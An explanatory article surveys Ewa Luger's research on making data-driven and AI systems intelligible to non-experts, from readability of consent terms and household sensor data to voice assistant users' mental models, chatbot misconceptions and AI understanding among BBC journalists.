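# Ewa Luger on Making AI Systems Understandable to Ordinary Users

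## From informed consent to understandable data, 2012 to 2016

Ewa Luger holds the Chair of Human-Data Interaction at the University of Edinburgh. She studies whether people understand the computer systems that collect and act on data about them well enough to agree to, question or refuse those systems. Luger and her co-authors begin with the user, whereas much technical work on explaining artificial intelligence begins with the algorithm. Their user is usually a non-expert, someone without technical knowledge of AI but perhaps highly skilled in another field. Between 2012 and 2016 they studied consent forms, energy contracts and household sensors; interviews about voice assistants and work with the BBC came later. Luger led some of these studies, and colleagues or a doctoral student led others.

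Luger came to academic research late. Her staff profile, Edinburgh College of Art's *Ewa Luger*, lists fifteen years (1999 to 2014) at the adult-learning organisation NIACE, where she worked on digital exclusion with marginalised communities. In an interview, Data-Driven Innovation's *Dr Ewa Luger*, she recalls that many of these people struggled with basic computer skills and relied on someone else to complete essential tasks online, and that technology could be "as much a barrier as an enabler". Her first degrees were in politics and international relations. In 2014 she completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of Nottingham on consent, then moved to Microsoft Research in Cambridge and later to Edinburgh. She became a full professor there in 2022, according to Horizon CDT's *Dr Ewa Luger*. In the Data-Driven Innovation interview she calls her agenda "moral and understandable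 data-driven systems", and says other people tend to call the same work data or AI ethics.

### Explainability, intelligibility and legibility

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on the output of a scoring system. Explainability is the capacity of that system, or of a method applied to it, to give reasons for its output, such as how much weight income and a missed payment carried. Intelligibility is the degree to which a particular person can understand what the system does well enough for her own purposes. The applicant may want to know what to change before she applies again, and she may not be able to work that out from a list of weights. Legibility concerns the data about her, including whether she can see that the lender holds a record of a missed payment, recognise it as the month she moved house, and follow how it affected the score.

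A European Commission expert group uses "explainability" to mean roughly what Wortman Vaughan and Wallach call "intelligibility" in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach prefer "intelligibility" because it draws attention to who is doing the understanding. They suggest that a refused applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision, but that this answer may be of little use to a data scientist looking for a fault in the same model.

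They also describe an experiment, run with collaborators, in which showing people how a model worked did not always help them understand it. Lay participants recruited online predicted apartment prices with the help of a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features of each apartment or eight, and whether participants could see its internal weights or only a black box. Everyone saw the same apartment details and the same predictions. Participants who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing when a model had made a sizable mistake, probably because they had too much to take in.

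Wortman Vaughan and Wallach trace the term to Bellotti and Edwards, in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001). Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and were writing about "context aware" systems, which sense their surroundings and act on what they infer. They argued that such a system must be able to show its users what it has detected or inferred, the basis for that inference, and what it is doing as a result. Their example is a thermostat. It can measure temperature, but it cannot detect that a room is too hot for someone who has just come back from a jog, so she has to decide that herself. She can do so because the thermostat displays its target temperature. If the room stays hot while the display shows a reasonable setting, she can work out that something has broken. She is using a mental model, a person's working picture of how a system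 operates and what it can do. If the thermostat or its setting were hidden, the system might still run perfectly well, but she would have no way to form that model.

Bellotti and Edwards paired intelligibility with accountability, by which they meant users should have to answer to one another when a system carries information between them. They mention a system at Apple that played a sound whenever a colleague opened a user's shared folders. People had shared the folders voluntarily, but some still felt invaded when they learned how often strangers looked inside.

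### Measuring whether people could read what they agreed to

Online services treat a click on "I agree" as informed consent, which assumes that the person clicking could have understood the terms. Luger, Stuart Moran and Tom Rodden tested that assumption on the terms and conditions of UK energy suppliers in *Consent for All* (2013), a paper for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Nearly every household needs an energy contract, including those Luger had worked with at NIACE. The terms were far harder than a functionally literate adult could be expected to manage. The Behavioural Insights Team drew on this finding in *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review for businesses.

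The three researchers scored the contracts with SMOG, the Simple Measure of Gobbledygook, a formula that estimates reading difficulty from long words and sentence length:

grade = 3.1291 + 1.0430 × √(words of three or more syllables × 30 ÷ sentences)

For a passage of 30 sentences containing 144 words of three or more syllables, the 30s cancel, the square root of 144 is 12, and the grade is 1.0430 × 12 + 3.1291, or about 15.6. Halving the number of long words to 72 lowers the grade to about 12.0.

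The paper also introduced Literatin, a browser plug-in that scored the terms on a web page and compared the result with the scores of well-known books. In late 2013 Richard Mortier, a computer scientist at Nottingham, ran several companies' terms through it, and Quartz reported the results in *Google's new terms of service are harder to read than Beowulf*. The last column below, calculated by reversing the formula, shows how many long words an average sentence must contain to produce each score.

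| Text | SMOG grade | Long words per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's terms | 19.39 | 8.1 |
| Windows Live's terms | just over 17 | about 6 |
| Google's terms | 15.48 | 4.7 |
| *The Iliad*, *Les Misérables* | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| *Beowulf* | 13.9 | 3.6 |
| Luger's suggested level | about 12 | 2.4 |

By Literatin's measure, 43% of adults in England could not have read Google's terms. Luger told the reporter that about 85% of the population could read text written at about grade 12. She did not accuse Google of bad faith, saying that people who have never worked in literacy do not necessarily think about how many readers struggle with complex words.

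These population figures are somewhat uncertain because people interpreted the readability scores differently. Quartz matched a score of 15.48 to a reading age of 15 to 18. In *midata* (2013), a Nottingham colleague who blogs as drdrmc took a score of 18.6 for one social media site's privacy policy to mean 18.6 years of education. By that measure, Google's terms would require a couple of years at university. The choice of interpretation changes the estimated share of the public unable to understand the texts, but not how the texts rank in difficulty.

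A larger weakness is that SMOG counts only syllables and sentences. In an energy contract, "electricity" counts as a hard word and "lien" as an easy one. The Government of Canada's *Readability formulas, programs and tools* makes the same criticism, using "writ" and "ennui" as examples, and quotes a US health agency's warning that formulas don't measure whether words are familiar to the reader or whether sentences are clear and cohesive. The table also includes *Beowulf*, which almost no modern reader could understand in the original Old English, whatever its syllable count.

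The score is also easy to cheat. Splitting each of the 30 sentences in the worked example in two, with every word left in place, lowers the grade from 15.6 to 12.0, the level Luger recommended. *Research shows most online consumer contracts are incomprehensible but still legally binding*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who later studied online contracts, raises the concern that companies would do something like this if the law relied on scores alone. *Assessing plain and intelligible language in the Consumer Rights Act*, which reports an experiment with several reading scores on insurance contracts, concludes that the scores can help to decide whether a contract is in plain language, but that businesses, regulators and courts need better tools.

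The case against the energy contracts still holds up reasonably well, because it depends only on the claim that many readers can't follow prose dense with long words and long sentences. But a low difficulty score is poor evidence that anyone has understood a text, and measuring understanding requires testing people. The Behavioural Insights Team did this in randomised trials with nearly 8,000 consumers, comparing 24 ways of presenting the same kinds of terms, including summary boxes and cues about reading time.

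Companies have not solved the problem. A study reported on Oxford Law Blogs (2023) found that terms of use and privacy policies were substantially longer than in earlier research. Kang and McCosker (2026), in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, examined 13 major platforms and found high linguistic complexity and widespread non-committal language. SMOG scores would not reflect the non-committal language, because a clause saying that a company "may share" data uses short words.

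### From readable text to understandable systems

Even a plainly written contract describes the data before any data exist, and redrafting cannot fix that. Luger's doctorate dealt with ubiquitous computing, the building of sensors and computers into ordinary surroundings. She had seen research showing that consent worked badly on websites and, according to Horizon CDT's *Dr Ewa Luger (2009 cohort)*, questioned how far the same models could transfer to more pervasive systems. Unlike a website, a motion sensor in a hallway has no page on which to put a consent button. It collects data for months, may pick up visitors who have agreed to nothing, and can feed inferences that nobody had in mind at the start. Moran, Luger and Rodden (2014), in *An emerging tool kit for attaining informed consent in UbiComp*, judged existing methods of obtaining consent "outdated and inappropriate" for such systems.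 Mortier made a related complaint about ordinary websites, telling Quartz that users were either in or out and that companies gave them no effective way to withdraw later.

Mortier later led the paper that gave this wider problem its usual name, human-data interaction. The term refers to the study of how people understand, control and negotiate over data about them and the systems that use it. It originally had a narrower meaning. In Elmqvist's *Embodied Human-Data Interaction* (2011), it referred to analysts exploring large and complex datasets. *Human-Data Interaction* (Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues, 2014) focused instead on the people whom the data describe. Luger did not co-write the 2014 paper, but it cites *Consent for All* among the work that had already recognised the need for legibility.

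They set out three principles, and the refused loan can illustrate each of them. Legibility means that the applicant can understand both the data and the processing. Mortier and colleagues argue that transparency is not enough, because a lender could publish every technical detail and she might still not understand it. Lenders also have a motive not to publish, since their algorithms are valuable intellectual property. Agency is her capacity to act within the system, whether by opting in or out, correcting the record of the missed payment, or challenging what the lender inferred from it. The researchers do not expect everyone to manage their data constantly, but they want people to be able to step in when curiosity or harm gives them a reason. Negotiability covers how these arrangements change as her attitudes change and as society forms norms about what lenders may look at, and how they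 vary with the law in different countries.

Legibility comes first in this scheme because people cannot deliberately control what they do not understand. The scheme does not specify what makes data legible, or whether a clear display would be enough.

### Sensors in three homes

In *This has to be the cats* (2016), Tolmie, Crabtree and colleagues used a practical test to challenge the popular "big data" claim that the small traces people leave behind amount to a story of their lives that a computer can read. Peter Tolmie led the study, and Luger, by then at Microsoft Research, was one of its five authors.

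The team fitted three UK homes with sensors for about two months. These recorded temperature, humidity, light and motion in kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living areas, and another sensor tracked the electricity supply. A small computer collected the readings and plotted them over time on a simple graph. A retired person and their semi-retired partner lived in one home, a family with a daughter still at home in another, and a family with children aged ten and seven in the third. Because the data might be sensitive, the team chose the homes of project members. None of these members were computing experts, and none had installed the equipment or conducted the interviews. After three or four weeks, an ethnographer sat down with each household and filmed its members talking through the graphs.

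The title comes from a couple whom the paper calls Frank and Susannah. They usually left for work at about 7.40, yet the graph showed movement at noon. "So this has to be the cats because we're not in," Susannah concluded. Then she noticed that one burst had lasted about eight minutes, which seemed long. She considered where each cat slept and what would make it get up before she was satisfied with the explanation. The sensor had recorded only when and where there was motion, and the couple supplied the rest of the explanation.

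The same thing happened with much duller readings. The temperature in one kitchen dropped regularly on certain days, which Connie knew was because her husband Andrew left the garage door open while he worked out there, and the cold came along the corridor. In another kitchen, heat and humidity rose together. Software might have labelled that "cooking", but Becky saw Ron coming home and making a stew. Tolmie and colleagues call the effort of explaining to someone else what has been going on "articulation work". It draws on household routines, which members rarely spell out because they all know them already. It also depends on who is asking, and people might well tell a service provider something different from what they told a researcher.

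The households did not always read their data correctly. Andrew attributed a spike in bathroom humidity to one of his own long showers, until Connie pointed out that he had been away that day. The paper also does not independently check the explanations involving cats. It gives good evidence that people need local knowledge to make sense of such data, but much weaker evidence that their explanations are true. It covers only three professional households with ties to the project, so it cannot show how often the difficulty arises elsewhere. Cleverer software would reduce the need for local knowledge, perhaps by learning that movement in an empty house often means a pet, but someone would still have to supply details such as Ron's existence.

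The authors consider the objection that crude patterns can reveal private facts even if no machine understands a single event. They grant it some truth, but reply that a system built to act, for instance by turning the heating up or down, needs to know what people are doing as well as where they are, so the greater risk is a false picture of someone's life. This seems right about services but too relaxed about snooping. A stranger who wanted to know only when the family was usually out could probably have learned it from a few weeks of graphs, even if cats caused some of the readings.

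Inside the homes, Tolmie and colleagues noticed something closer to Apple's noisy folders. Connie discovered from the light readings that Andrew showered with the light on in daylight, and he had to explain himself. Susannah realised she could now see when her children went to the toilet, and spoke of "a sense of invasion". The households had consented at the start, but a form signed in advance could hardly have prepared them for such moments. Tolmie and colleagues conclude that agreement "up front" is not enough, because each new look at the data calls for a fresh decision about what to explain and to whom. They ask designers for tools that let people annotate their data, discuss it and hold some of it back, without having to account for every hour of the day.

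In a footnote they extend the demand to algorithms. Designers will have to show how a system reaches its judgements, in a form that ordinary people can fit into their everyday reasoning. They expect this to be difficult because the methods often involve sophisticated statistics. Frank and Susannah had a graph and knew the house it described, whereas the users of voice assistants whom Luger interviewed with Abigail Sellen, in work published the same year, had to form their mental models from conversation.

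## What users believed about voice assistants, 2014 to 2018

In 2015 the best-known voice assistants were Apple's Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana. *Like Having a Really bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) classes them as conversational agents, systems that carry out tasks through dialogue. Apple had launched Siri in 2011, but most research on talking machines still took place in laboratories or with purpose-built systems such as a museum guide. Luger and Sellen, who both worked at Microsoft Research, wanted to know why people used the commercial assistants in everyday life and what stopped people from using them more.

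### Fourteen regular users

The researchers used an open call by email and social media to recruit people who considered themselves regular users and had used an assistant for at least a month. Nine men and five women took part, twelve of them British. They included a magazine editor, a homemaker, a data analyst and a man who advised people on health technology at home. Ten used Siri and five used Google Now, including two who used both. The only Cortana user had switched her phone to American settings because Microsoft had not yet launched Cortana in the UK.

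Luger and Sellen interviewed all the participants by telephone or Skype between November 2014 and February 2015. Each interview lasted between 20 and 49 minutes. They asked about technical knowledge, habits, feelings and limitations, and had each person describe at least one use step by step. They labelled statements in the transcripts, grouped the labels into issues, and grouped the issues into a few themes. They kept recruiting until further interviews added nothing new.

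Most people asked for small things, especially the weather and reminders, when their hands were busy. Adam cycled to work, Rob drove, and Sarah worked at home while looking after two small children. People often began with an ordinary sentence, such as a question about whether to take an umbrella, and cut it down until it worked. They dropped words, slowed down and even changed their accents. Viv had found that the word "weather" alone was enough. Graham, one of two people who called themselves serious users, had told Siri who his parents were so that it could remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house.

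Half of the participants said they did not know what their assistant could do. Dan found the possibilities so broad that, he said, "I just feel lost". Users were also unsure what the assistant was doing at a given moment, how it was doing it, whether its abilities changed over time, and whether any change came from their own use. Only the four most technical people had much idea whether it learned, and even they were not always certain. If Rob exaggerates his pronunciation and gets better results after a month, the improvement may come from his learning to talk to the phone or from the phone learning to recognise his speech. He needs to know which before he can decide whether more practice is worthwhile.

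### Two gulfs and a question about tomorrow

Luger and Sellen explained these difficulties with two terms from the cognitive scientist Don Norman. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman calls the difficulty of working out how to operate something the gulf of execution, and the difficulty of working out what happened the gulf of evaluation. He divides an action into seven stages. A person first forms a goal. She then crosses the gulf of execution by planning an action, specifying the steps and performing them, and the gulf of evaluation by perceiving the result, interpreting it and comparing it with what she wanted. A drawer handle helps with execution because it shows where to pull. Feedback helps with evaluation, and a good mental model helps with both.

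Allan, a PhD student, described meeting both gulfs when he asked Siri about today's weather and then wanted tomorrow's. To get that forecast, he planned a follow-up question, chose the words "what about tomorrow" and said them, as he might have to another person. Siri offered to search the web for those words. Nothing had shown him that Siri would treat his follow-up as a new request and that he needed to say "weather" again, so he failed to cross the gulf of execution.

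The reply then left him with a problem of evaluation, because he could tell that he had not got what he wanted but not what to do about it. Siri had repeated his words, so he could rule out mishearing. But it might have had no forecast for tomorrow, in which case he should look elsewhere, or it might have had one and failed to connect the two questions, in which case he should say "weather tomorrow".

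Allan, one of the four most technical participants, settled on asking for one thing at a time and not following up. Many users limited their requests in this way. Luger and Sellen accept that this made the assistants more effective, but point out that it also discouraged people from finding further uses for them.

### Blame, jokes and checking

Participants with less technical knowledge tended to expect more at the start. When a task failed, they were more likely to conclude that the assistant could not learn, and they experimented less afterwards. Rob, a data analyst, was forgiving because he knew speech recognition was hard. Richard decided he had used the wrong words, and Dan said a failure was "making me feel really stupid".

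Norman had described the same reaction to much simpler devices. His landlady could not open a jammed filing cabinet and apologised for being bad at mechanical things. Norman, who had some idea of the mechanism, wiggled the drawer, twisted it and finally banged it open. He thought people were wrong to blame themselves in such cases, because the fault lies in the design. Voice assistant users who think they chose the wrong words may also waste time rephrasing a request that the assistant could never have carried out.

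The assistants' jokes made users' expectations less realistic. All but one participant had begun by playing with the assistant, often by looking for "Easter eggs", scripted funny replies to particular phrases. This got people started, and several moved on to calendars and reminders. But a machine that can banter seems likely to understand a plain request. Denise was surprised that Siri "nailed the jokes" and then could not follow her. Sarah swore that Siri had once answered her sarcasm with sarcasm. The paper's title comes from her comparison of Siri to a really bad personal assistant.

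None of the Google Now users called the product "he" or "she", and they had a more accurate idea of what it could do. They saw it as hands-free search. There were only five of them, and people who wanted a plain tool may have chosen Google Now. But Graham, who used both products, also found Siri more personal and Google more task-oriented, which suggests that at least some of the difference came from the products.

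Users were careful about what they delegated. Once the assistant had set a few alarms correctly, they trusted a spoken confirmation for ordinary ones, but they wanted to see important alarms on the screen. Even the two serious users would not send a message without checking it first. Allan avoided voice dialling because he imagined it ringing somebody he had not spoken to for seven or eight years. These people had roughly calibrated their trust, relying on the system about as far as its reliability justified. But checking the screen meant stopping to look at the phone, and they were using the assistant because they were driving, cycling or holding a child.

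### Putting the explanation into the conversation

Luger and Sellen made four recommendations to designers:

- Reveal how intelligent the system is through its design.
- Reconsider what its jokes lead people to expect.
- Find ways to convey what it can and cannot do before it has visibly failed.
- Rethink feedback, and the purpose of the system, around hands-free use.

A better manual would satisfy none of these. A cyclist cannot read one while riding, and a paragraph about the limits of speech recognition would do little to correct the impression left by a week of jokes. The users got their wrong ideas from talking to the assistant, so the conversation has to correct them. Siri could have told Allan, for example, that it took each question separately and that he should try "weather tomorrow". Another participant, Andy, had already experienced something similar. When Siri read him a message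 aloud, it asked whether he would like to reply, and then went straight on to ask what he wanted to say. He learned from the question that Siri could send replies and that it was his turn to speak.

Luger and Sellen did not build or test any of this, and their advice on humour is hard to put into practice. Jokes attracted people to the assistants but also misled them about what the assistants could do, so removing the jokes may leave fewer but better-informed users. They suggest that humour might instead help people judge the system's intelligence, but they do not explain how.

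### The people the study missed

Luger and Sellen interviewed fourteen people, enough to show that these misunderstandings occur but not how common they are. The sample was mostly British and mostly male, and the study relied on what people remembered and how technical they seemed in an interview. Luger and Sellen report that all but one of the women found that their assistant could not reliably recognise their voice, a less consistent problem for the men, yet they also list among the study's limitations that they found no meaningful differences between genders. The sample included only four women, too few to settle the question, but it was worth pursuing because a few early failures were often enough to make someone give up on a task.

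The study also left out people who had tried an assistant and stopped. One survey from the period, cited by Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017) in *What can I help you with?*, found that 98% of iPhone owners had used Siri but only 30% used it regularly. For their own study, Cowan and colleagues recruited 20 people from a university community who had used Siri, eleven of them women. More than half were not using it at the time, and only one used it more than once a day. Each person tried six tasks, such as sending a text and finding the calories in their last meal, and joined a group discussion the next day.

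Much of what Cowan and colleagues' participants said matched the earlier interviews. They spoke in clipped commands, checked alarms that Siri claimed to have set, and complained that "hands-free" use kept sending them back to the screen. One asked Siri to text John and was told to tap on the right John. Embarrassment mattered more to this group. Several would not use Siri on a bus, and one compared using it to "talking to the wall". Some also doubted that an assistant should imitate a person. Cowan and colleagues suggest that a less human voice might give users a more accurate idea of an assistant's abilities. Luger and Sellen had a similar worry about jokes.

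Cowan and colleagues' participants worried about privacy, a subject largely absent from the 2016 paper. Most were sure that Apple kept everything they said, many suspected that it sold the data to advertisers, and some had turned features off as a result. They tended to be more protective of messages to a partner than of bank details. Cowan and colleagues think these fears may help explain why some people become regular users and others do not. That is plausible, but Luger and Sellen concentrated on how the interaction went, so their regular users may have had the same worries and not been asked about them. Cowan and colleagues recommend asking for consent repeatedly instead of once, a recommendation also made in the earlier study of household sensors.

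This second study provides the missing evidence on women and occasional users. It does not test the claim that less technical people expect more and blame themselves, because nearly all the participants rated their technical skill as intermediate or advanced.

### Players and files

Two other projects that Luger joined looked at how people form a model of an unfamiliar system. *Spontaneous Interactions with a Virtually Embodied Intelligent Assistant in Minecraft* (Allison, Luger and Hofmann, 2017) reports on the first, in which the researchers gave 18 school-aged players a computer-controlled companion that seemed to learn from them. The companion was a "Wizard of Oz" prototype, meaning that a hidden person did the work of the software. The researchers counted nine main ways players tried to interact with the companion and teach it, four through the game controls and five by typing. *How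 Players Speak to an Intelligent Game Character Using Natural Language Messages* (Allison, Luger and Hofmann, 2018) analyses the 186 messages the players typed, about ten each.

The voice-assistant users were mostly unsure whether their system could learn. The Minecraft players tried to teach theirs without being told how, using both words and actions. Designers therefore have to allow for several ways of teaching and make clear which ones work. Because a person stood in for the software, the experiment could not show how players would have revised their ideas after a failure like the one Allan experienced.

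The second project was about computer files rather than conversation. A file looks like one object in one place, which is accurate enough on a single machine but misleading once copies exist on a phone, in an email and on somebody else's cloud drive. Deleting "the file" may then leave several copies behind. A Microsoft Research team led by Siân Lindley, working with Luger, who was by then at Edinburgh, tried to give users a better picture. In *Exploring New Metaphors for a Networked World through the File Biography* (2018), Lindley, Smyth and colleagues proposed a timeline of a file's versions, its copies in different places, and what each person had done to it. They also proposed splitting the command "share" into more exact ones. To "show" a document would let someone read it, to "entrust" it would let them edit or delete it, and the owner could later "withdraw" it.

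The team asked ten people, including school students, programmers and gamers, to sketch such histories for their own work. Then six colleagues used a simple version inside Microsoft Word for up to six months while writing research papers. One thought a co-author's draft was full of odd jumps until the timeline showed the order in which she had written it. People also wanted to see others' mistakes but hide their own early drafts. The Word tool tracked only versions, and its six users worked in the same laboratory as its designers, so neither study tested whether the new commands would help ordinary people keep control of their copies. Lindley and colleagues add a way to correct a mental model without explanatory text, by changing what the user sees and which commands are available.

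### Which findings still apply to chatbots

The assistants that Luger and Sellen studied are obsolete. Current chatbots can hold long conversations and easily answer questions like Allan's. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) began each session by asking Microsoft's Copilot about the weather in London and then about the UV index, to show that it could use context from earlier in the conversation. Their 20 participants were students at King's College London, 17 of them women, who had used other conversational systems but not Copilot. Each looked up the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out in the city while thinking aloud. Copilot ran on GPT-4, which newer models have far surpassed, so the results are better evidence about users than about what chatbots can do.

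Participants still often blamed themselves when Copilot returned the wrong thing, thinking they should have written a better prompt. They had picked up their methods from trial and error, friends and social media, and the methods conflicted. Some gave as much detail as possible because they believed longer prompts produced fuller answers, while others kept prompts short because they believed Copilot missed details in long ones. Nobody mentioned using the vendor's guidance or asked Copilot how it produced its answers. This suggests that an explanation will not reach many people if they have to look for it.

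Most participants pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. This was fairly accurate, since the system bases its answers on a web search, and it displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it worked. Many also believed that asking the same question later would produce the same answer if the sources had not changed. That assumption is less safe, because a chatbot writes new text each time.

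A similar belief seems to be common among the wider public. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026), on Punya Mishra's blog, independently analyzes their data. Of those surveyed, 45% said that a tool like ChatGPT answers a question by looking up an exact answer in a database, and 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses.

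The divide between technical and non-technical users has partly persisted too. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical answers. People with a computing background or long experience of chatbots treated these as errors and carried on, while novices thought the machine had produced them of its own accord and found them unsettling. Luger and Sellen's less technical users similarly talked about Siri as a person.

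Technical knowledge helps users less in judging whether a system learns from them. ChatGPT and other chatbots can now remember past conversations, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT initiated most changes to its memory without the user asking. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), people of every technical background admitted that they did not know how the feature worked, and one was unsure whether it existed. In 2015, someone who did not understand whether Siri learned from them might have wasted some effort trying to train it. Today, a user with the same uncertainty may not realise that a chatbot has stored something personal.

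How users check for mistakes has changed most. Siri's users looked at the screen because they expected mistakes, and a call to the wrong person was obvious. The students knew that chatbots invent things and said they would check anything with real consequences. But when Copilot attached a citation to a factual claim, most took the citation as proof and did not open it. Their tasks were low-stakes, which may partly explain this. Those who did check often used a search engine, which they thought was also Copilot's source.

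One student, asking about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened a citation and judged it reliable because it seemed to come from the health service. The page advertised training in how to talk to people in distress, and "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, the student was confused, but still thought the answer was probably right because it sounded logical. Citations put an explanation inside the interaction, much as Luger and Sellen had wanted, but this one gave the student a reason to stop checking. Seymour and colleagues propose visible signs of low confidence, or a button that runs the same question through a search engine, but have not tested either.

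## What journalists and news audiences understood about AI, 2019 to 2025

Journalists often cannot avoid the AI in their newsroom's software, whereas people frustrated with Siri could stop using it. Journalists also have to answer for what the AI helps them publish. They are domain experts, meaning they know the work they use AI for, but most are not experts in the technology. From 2019 Luger studied this combination at the BBC, the UK's public service broadcaster. The public pays a fee to fund the BBC and expects accurate, impartial news. Accountability is therefore very important there, meaning that identifiable people must answer for editorial decisions and others can challenge them.

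### Where poor understanding got in the way

Luger and Bronwyn Jones, a former BBC reporter working at the University of Edinburgh, ran a project called Intelligible Cloud & Edge AI (ICE-AI) from September 2019 to May 2022. PETRAS, a British research centre for the security of internet-connected devices, funded the project, and the BBC was the partner. According to the University of Edinburgh, the project included two years of research inside the BBC's editorial, product and policy teams. It also led to a framework by Auste Simkute and colleagues for explaining algorithms to expert users.

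In *Intelligible Cloud & Edge AI (ICE-AI)*, a poster summarising the results, Luger and Jones report that poor intelligibility was a primary barrier to adopting AI at four levels: the system, the individual, the profession or organisation, and society. Software that chooses the stories in a news app is an example. Its workings may be too complex for anyone to explain. An editor may not know which stories it tends to favour, and the organisation may not have given any department the job of finding out. Readers may not know that software chose the stories, which makes it hard for them to object to the selection.

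Poor understanding did not keep AI out of newsrooms. Luger and Jones report that its use in news production was growing rapidly, but they judged that institutions were not ready for "responsible, effective and value-aligned adoption".

### Guesswork in the newsroom

The interview evidence comes from *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2022), a study led by Bronwyn Jones. Her co-author Rhianne Jones worked in the BBC's research and development department. By then news organisations had programs that wrote stories from data, recommenders that picked articles for each reader and voice assistants that read out the headlines. The researchers analysed documents and interviewed 14 BBC journalists to find out where the BBC used AI in producing news and how journalists made sense of it. They found that AI was becoming pervasive at the BBC while journalists relied on "guesswork and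 imagination" to work out what it did.

*Making news work* (Jones and Jones, 2024), a conference paper about the BBC research, describes what "everywhere and nowhere" meant to the people studied. Journalists believed that AI was somewhere inside the digital systems they depended on, but they could not point to it. Many repeated familiar claims that AI would be objective and free them from repetitive tasks, or that it would introduce errors and make them redundant. Unlike Siri's users, who knew when they were talking to Siri, a journalist who does not know that a tool uses AI has no particular reason to look for the mistakes AI makes.

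Jones and colleagues worry that journalists in this position will struggle to use AI responsibly, question its output or influence how their employer adopts it. They may also report on AI badly and pass their misunderstandings on to the public. Fourteen interviews at one very large broadcaster cannot show how common the guesswork was elsewhere. The interviews also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Journalists have probably had much more direct experience of AI since then, although using a chatbot does not teach them which other newsroom tools contain a model.

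### Training, routines and silos

Jones and colleagues argue that the problem is sociocultural as well as technical. Even if an engineer could list every factor behind a recommender's choice of stories, an editor would still have to decide whether the selection was impartial. In *Generative AI & Journalism*, a later review of risks, Jones, Jones and Luger (2023) explain that this decision is hard to turn into a specification because values such as fairness and balance do not reduce to simple rules, and journalists learn to apply them through experience and discussion with one another.

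The 2022 paper recommends that public service media build understanding among individuals, across the organisation and in the wider community. It omits the system, one of the four levels in ICE-AI. This omission is realistic, since a broadcaster can train its staff but cannot simplify a supplier's model. It also limits what the recommendations can achieve, because training cannot reveal what a supplier keeps secret.

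Other research supports the emphasis on organisation. For *A Question of Design*, researchers observed journalists and technologists at the BBC and interviewed journalists at The Times. They found that journalists were generally willing to try AI tools that helped them, but technologists struggled to fit the tools into newsroom routines. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (2025) identifies a more basic problem, which is that BBC departments lacked clearly defined responsibilities for transparency and explainability.

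Other news organisations share the BBC's difficulty. For *Knowledge Silos as a Barrier to Responsible AI Practices in Journalism*, Dodds, Vandendaele and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 editors, managers and journalists at four Dutch news organisations (de Telegraaf, de Volkskrant, NOS and RTL Nederland). They were looking for "knowledge silos", where one part of an organisation has information that other parts cannot easily get. Silos can separate managers from staff, or specialists of the same rank from one another. For example, a data scientist might know that a transcription tool gets certain names wrong, while the reporters who use it don't know this because they have never met her.

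Dodds and colleagues conclude that news organisations need better ways to share information about AI at all levels. If a colleague already knows the answer, reporters may gain more from knowing whom to ask than from general training. But the Dutch researchers also expect most newsrooms to buy ready-made products from large American companies, in which case there may be no colleague who knows the answer. Their sample averages three or four people per organisation, and they rightly call the evidence exploratory.

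### Answering for a machine's mistakes

A reporter normally justifies a claim by naming its source, which an editor can ask to see. In their 2023 review for journalists and newsroom leaders, Jones, Jones and Luger argue that generative AI undermines this editorial accountability because it produces plausible text with no traceable origin. OpenAI's terms still made users responsible for the accuracy of what they took from ChatGPT, so a reporter had to check almost everything independently.

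Sub-editors face a further problem because they are used to looking for human errors. The review mentions that the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested GPT-3 for writing fact boxes. The model invented numbers and connected facts wrongly, and its boxes took longer to sub-edit than those written by people.

Many chatbots now attach links to their answers, but the links help only if somebody opens them, and most of the students who tried Copilot did not. Reuters quotes Nathalie Malinarich of the BBC as saying that there is "always a human in the loop", but human supervision works only if that person knows what to look for. Jones and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, and of the opposite reaction, a blanket mistrust that would keep journalists away from useful tools.

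### Workshops about possible futures

Luger, Chris Elsden and Bronwyn Jones followed ICE-AI with a project at the BBC that ran from October 2022 to March 2023. Design Informatics' *Building Public Value via Intelligible AI (PubVIA)* sets out their plan to hold six workshops in which technologists and journalists would discuss scenarios of future AI and connected devices, help BBC policy teams write guidelines, and produce teaching materials. Scenarios give the two groups something concrete to argue about, because a reporter can say what a particular imagined tool would do to her job instead of hearing a lecture on machine learning.

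The project's toolkit, *Futures Thinking with Journalists*, is a 32-page resource pack for others who want to run such sessions. Bronwyn Jones and Rhianne Jones wrote it without Luger. All three wrote the risk review, which drew on workshops with BBC staff and on interviews and focus groups with BBC journalists.

A January 2025 paper in the journal *Journalism* looks back on the BBC work from 2020 to 2023 as action research, in which researchers try to change the place they are studying. According to a summary in The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom*, most journalists used tools made by others and were "observers" of AI in their industry, with little say in how it developed. Bronwyn Jones, a co-author of the paper, recommends teaching journalists to distinguish between types of AI. She also wants managers to give them time away from regular duties to learn. Luger helped to write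 the risk review that came out of this work, but the summary does not mention her and she is not an author of the 2024 conference paper on the same research, so these sources give no basis for crediting the 2025 paper to her.

It is unknown whether any of this improved journalists' understanding. The descriptions of ICE-AI and PubVIA report no measured gain, and neither does The Journalist's Resource. Luger and Jones list the BBC's adoption of their strategy as an impact, but an organisation can adopt a strategy without its staff understanding AI any better. A simple test would have been to ask journalists, before and after a workshop, which of their tools used AI and where those tools were likely to fail.

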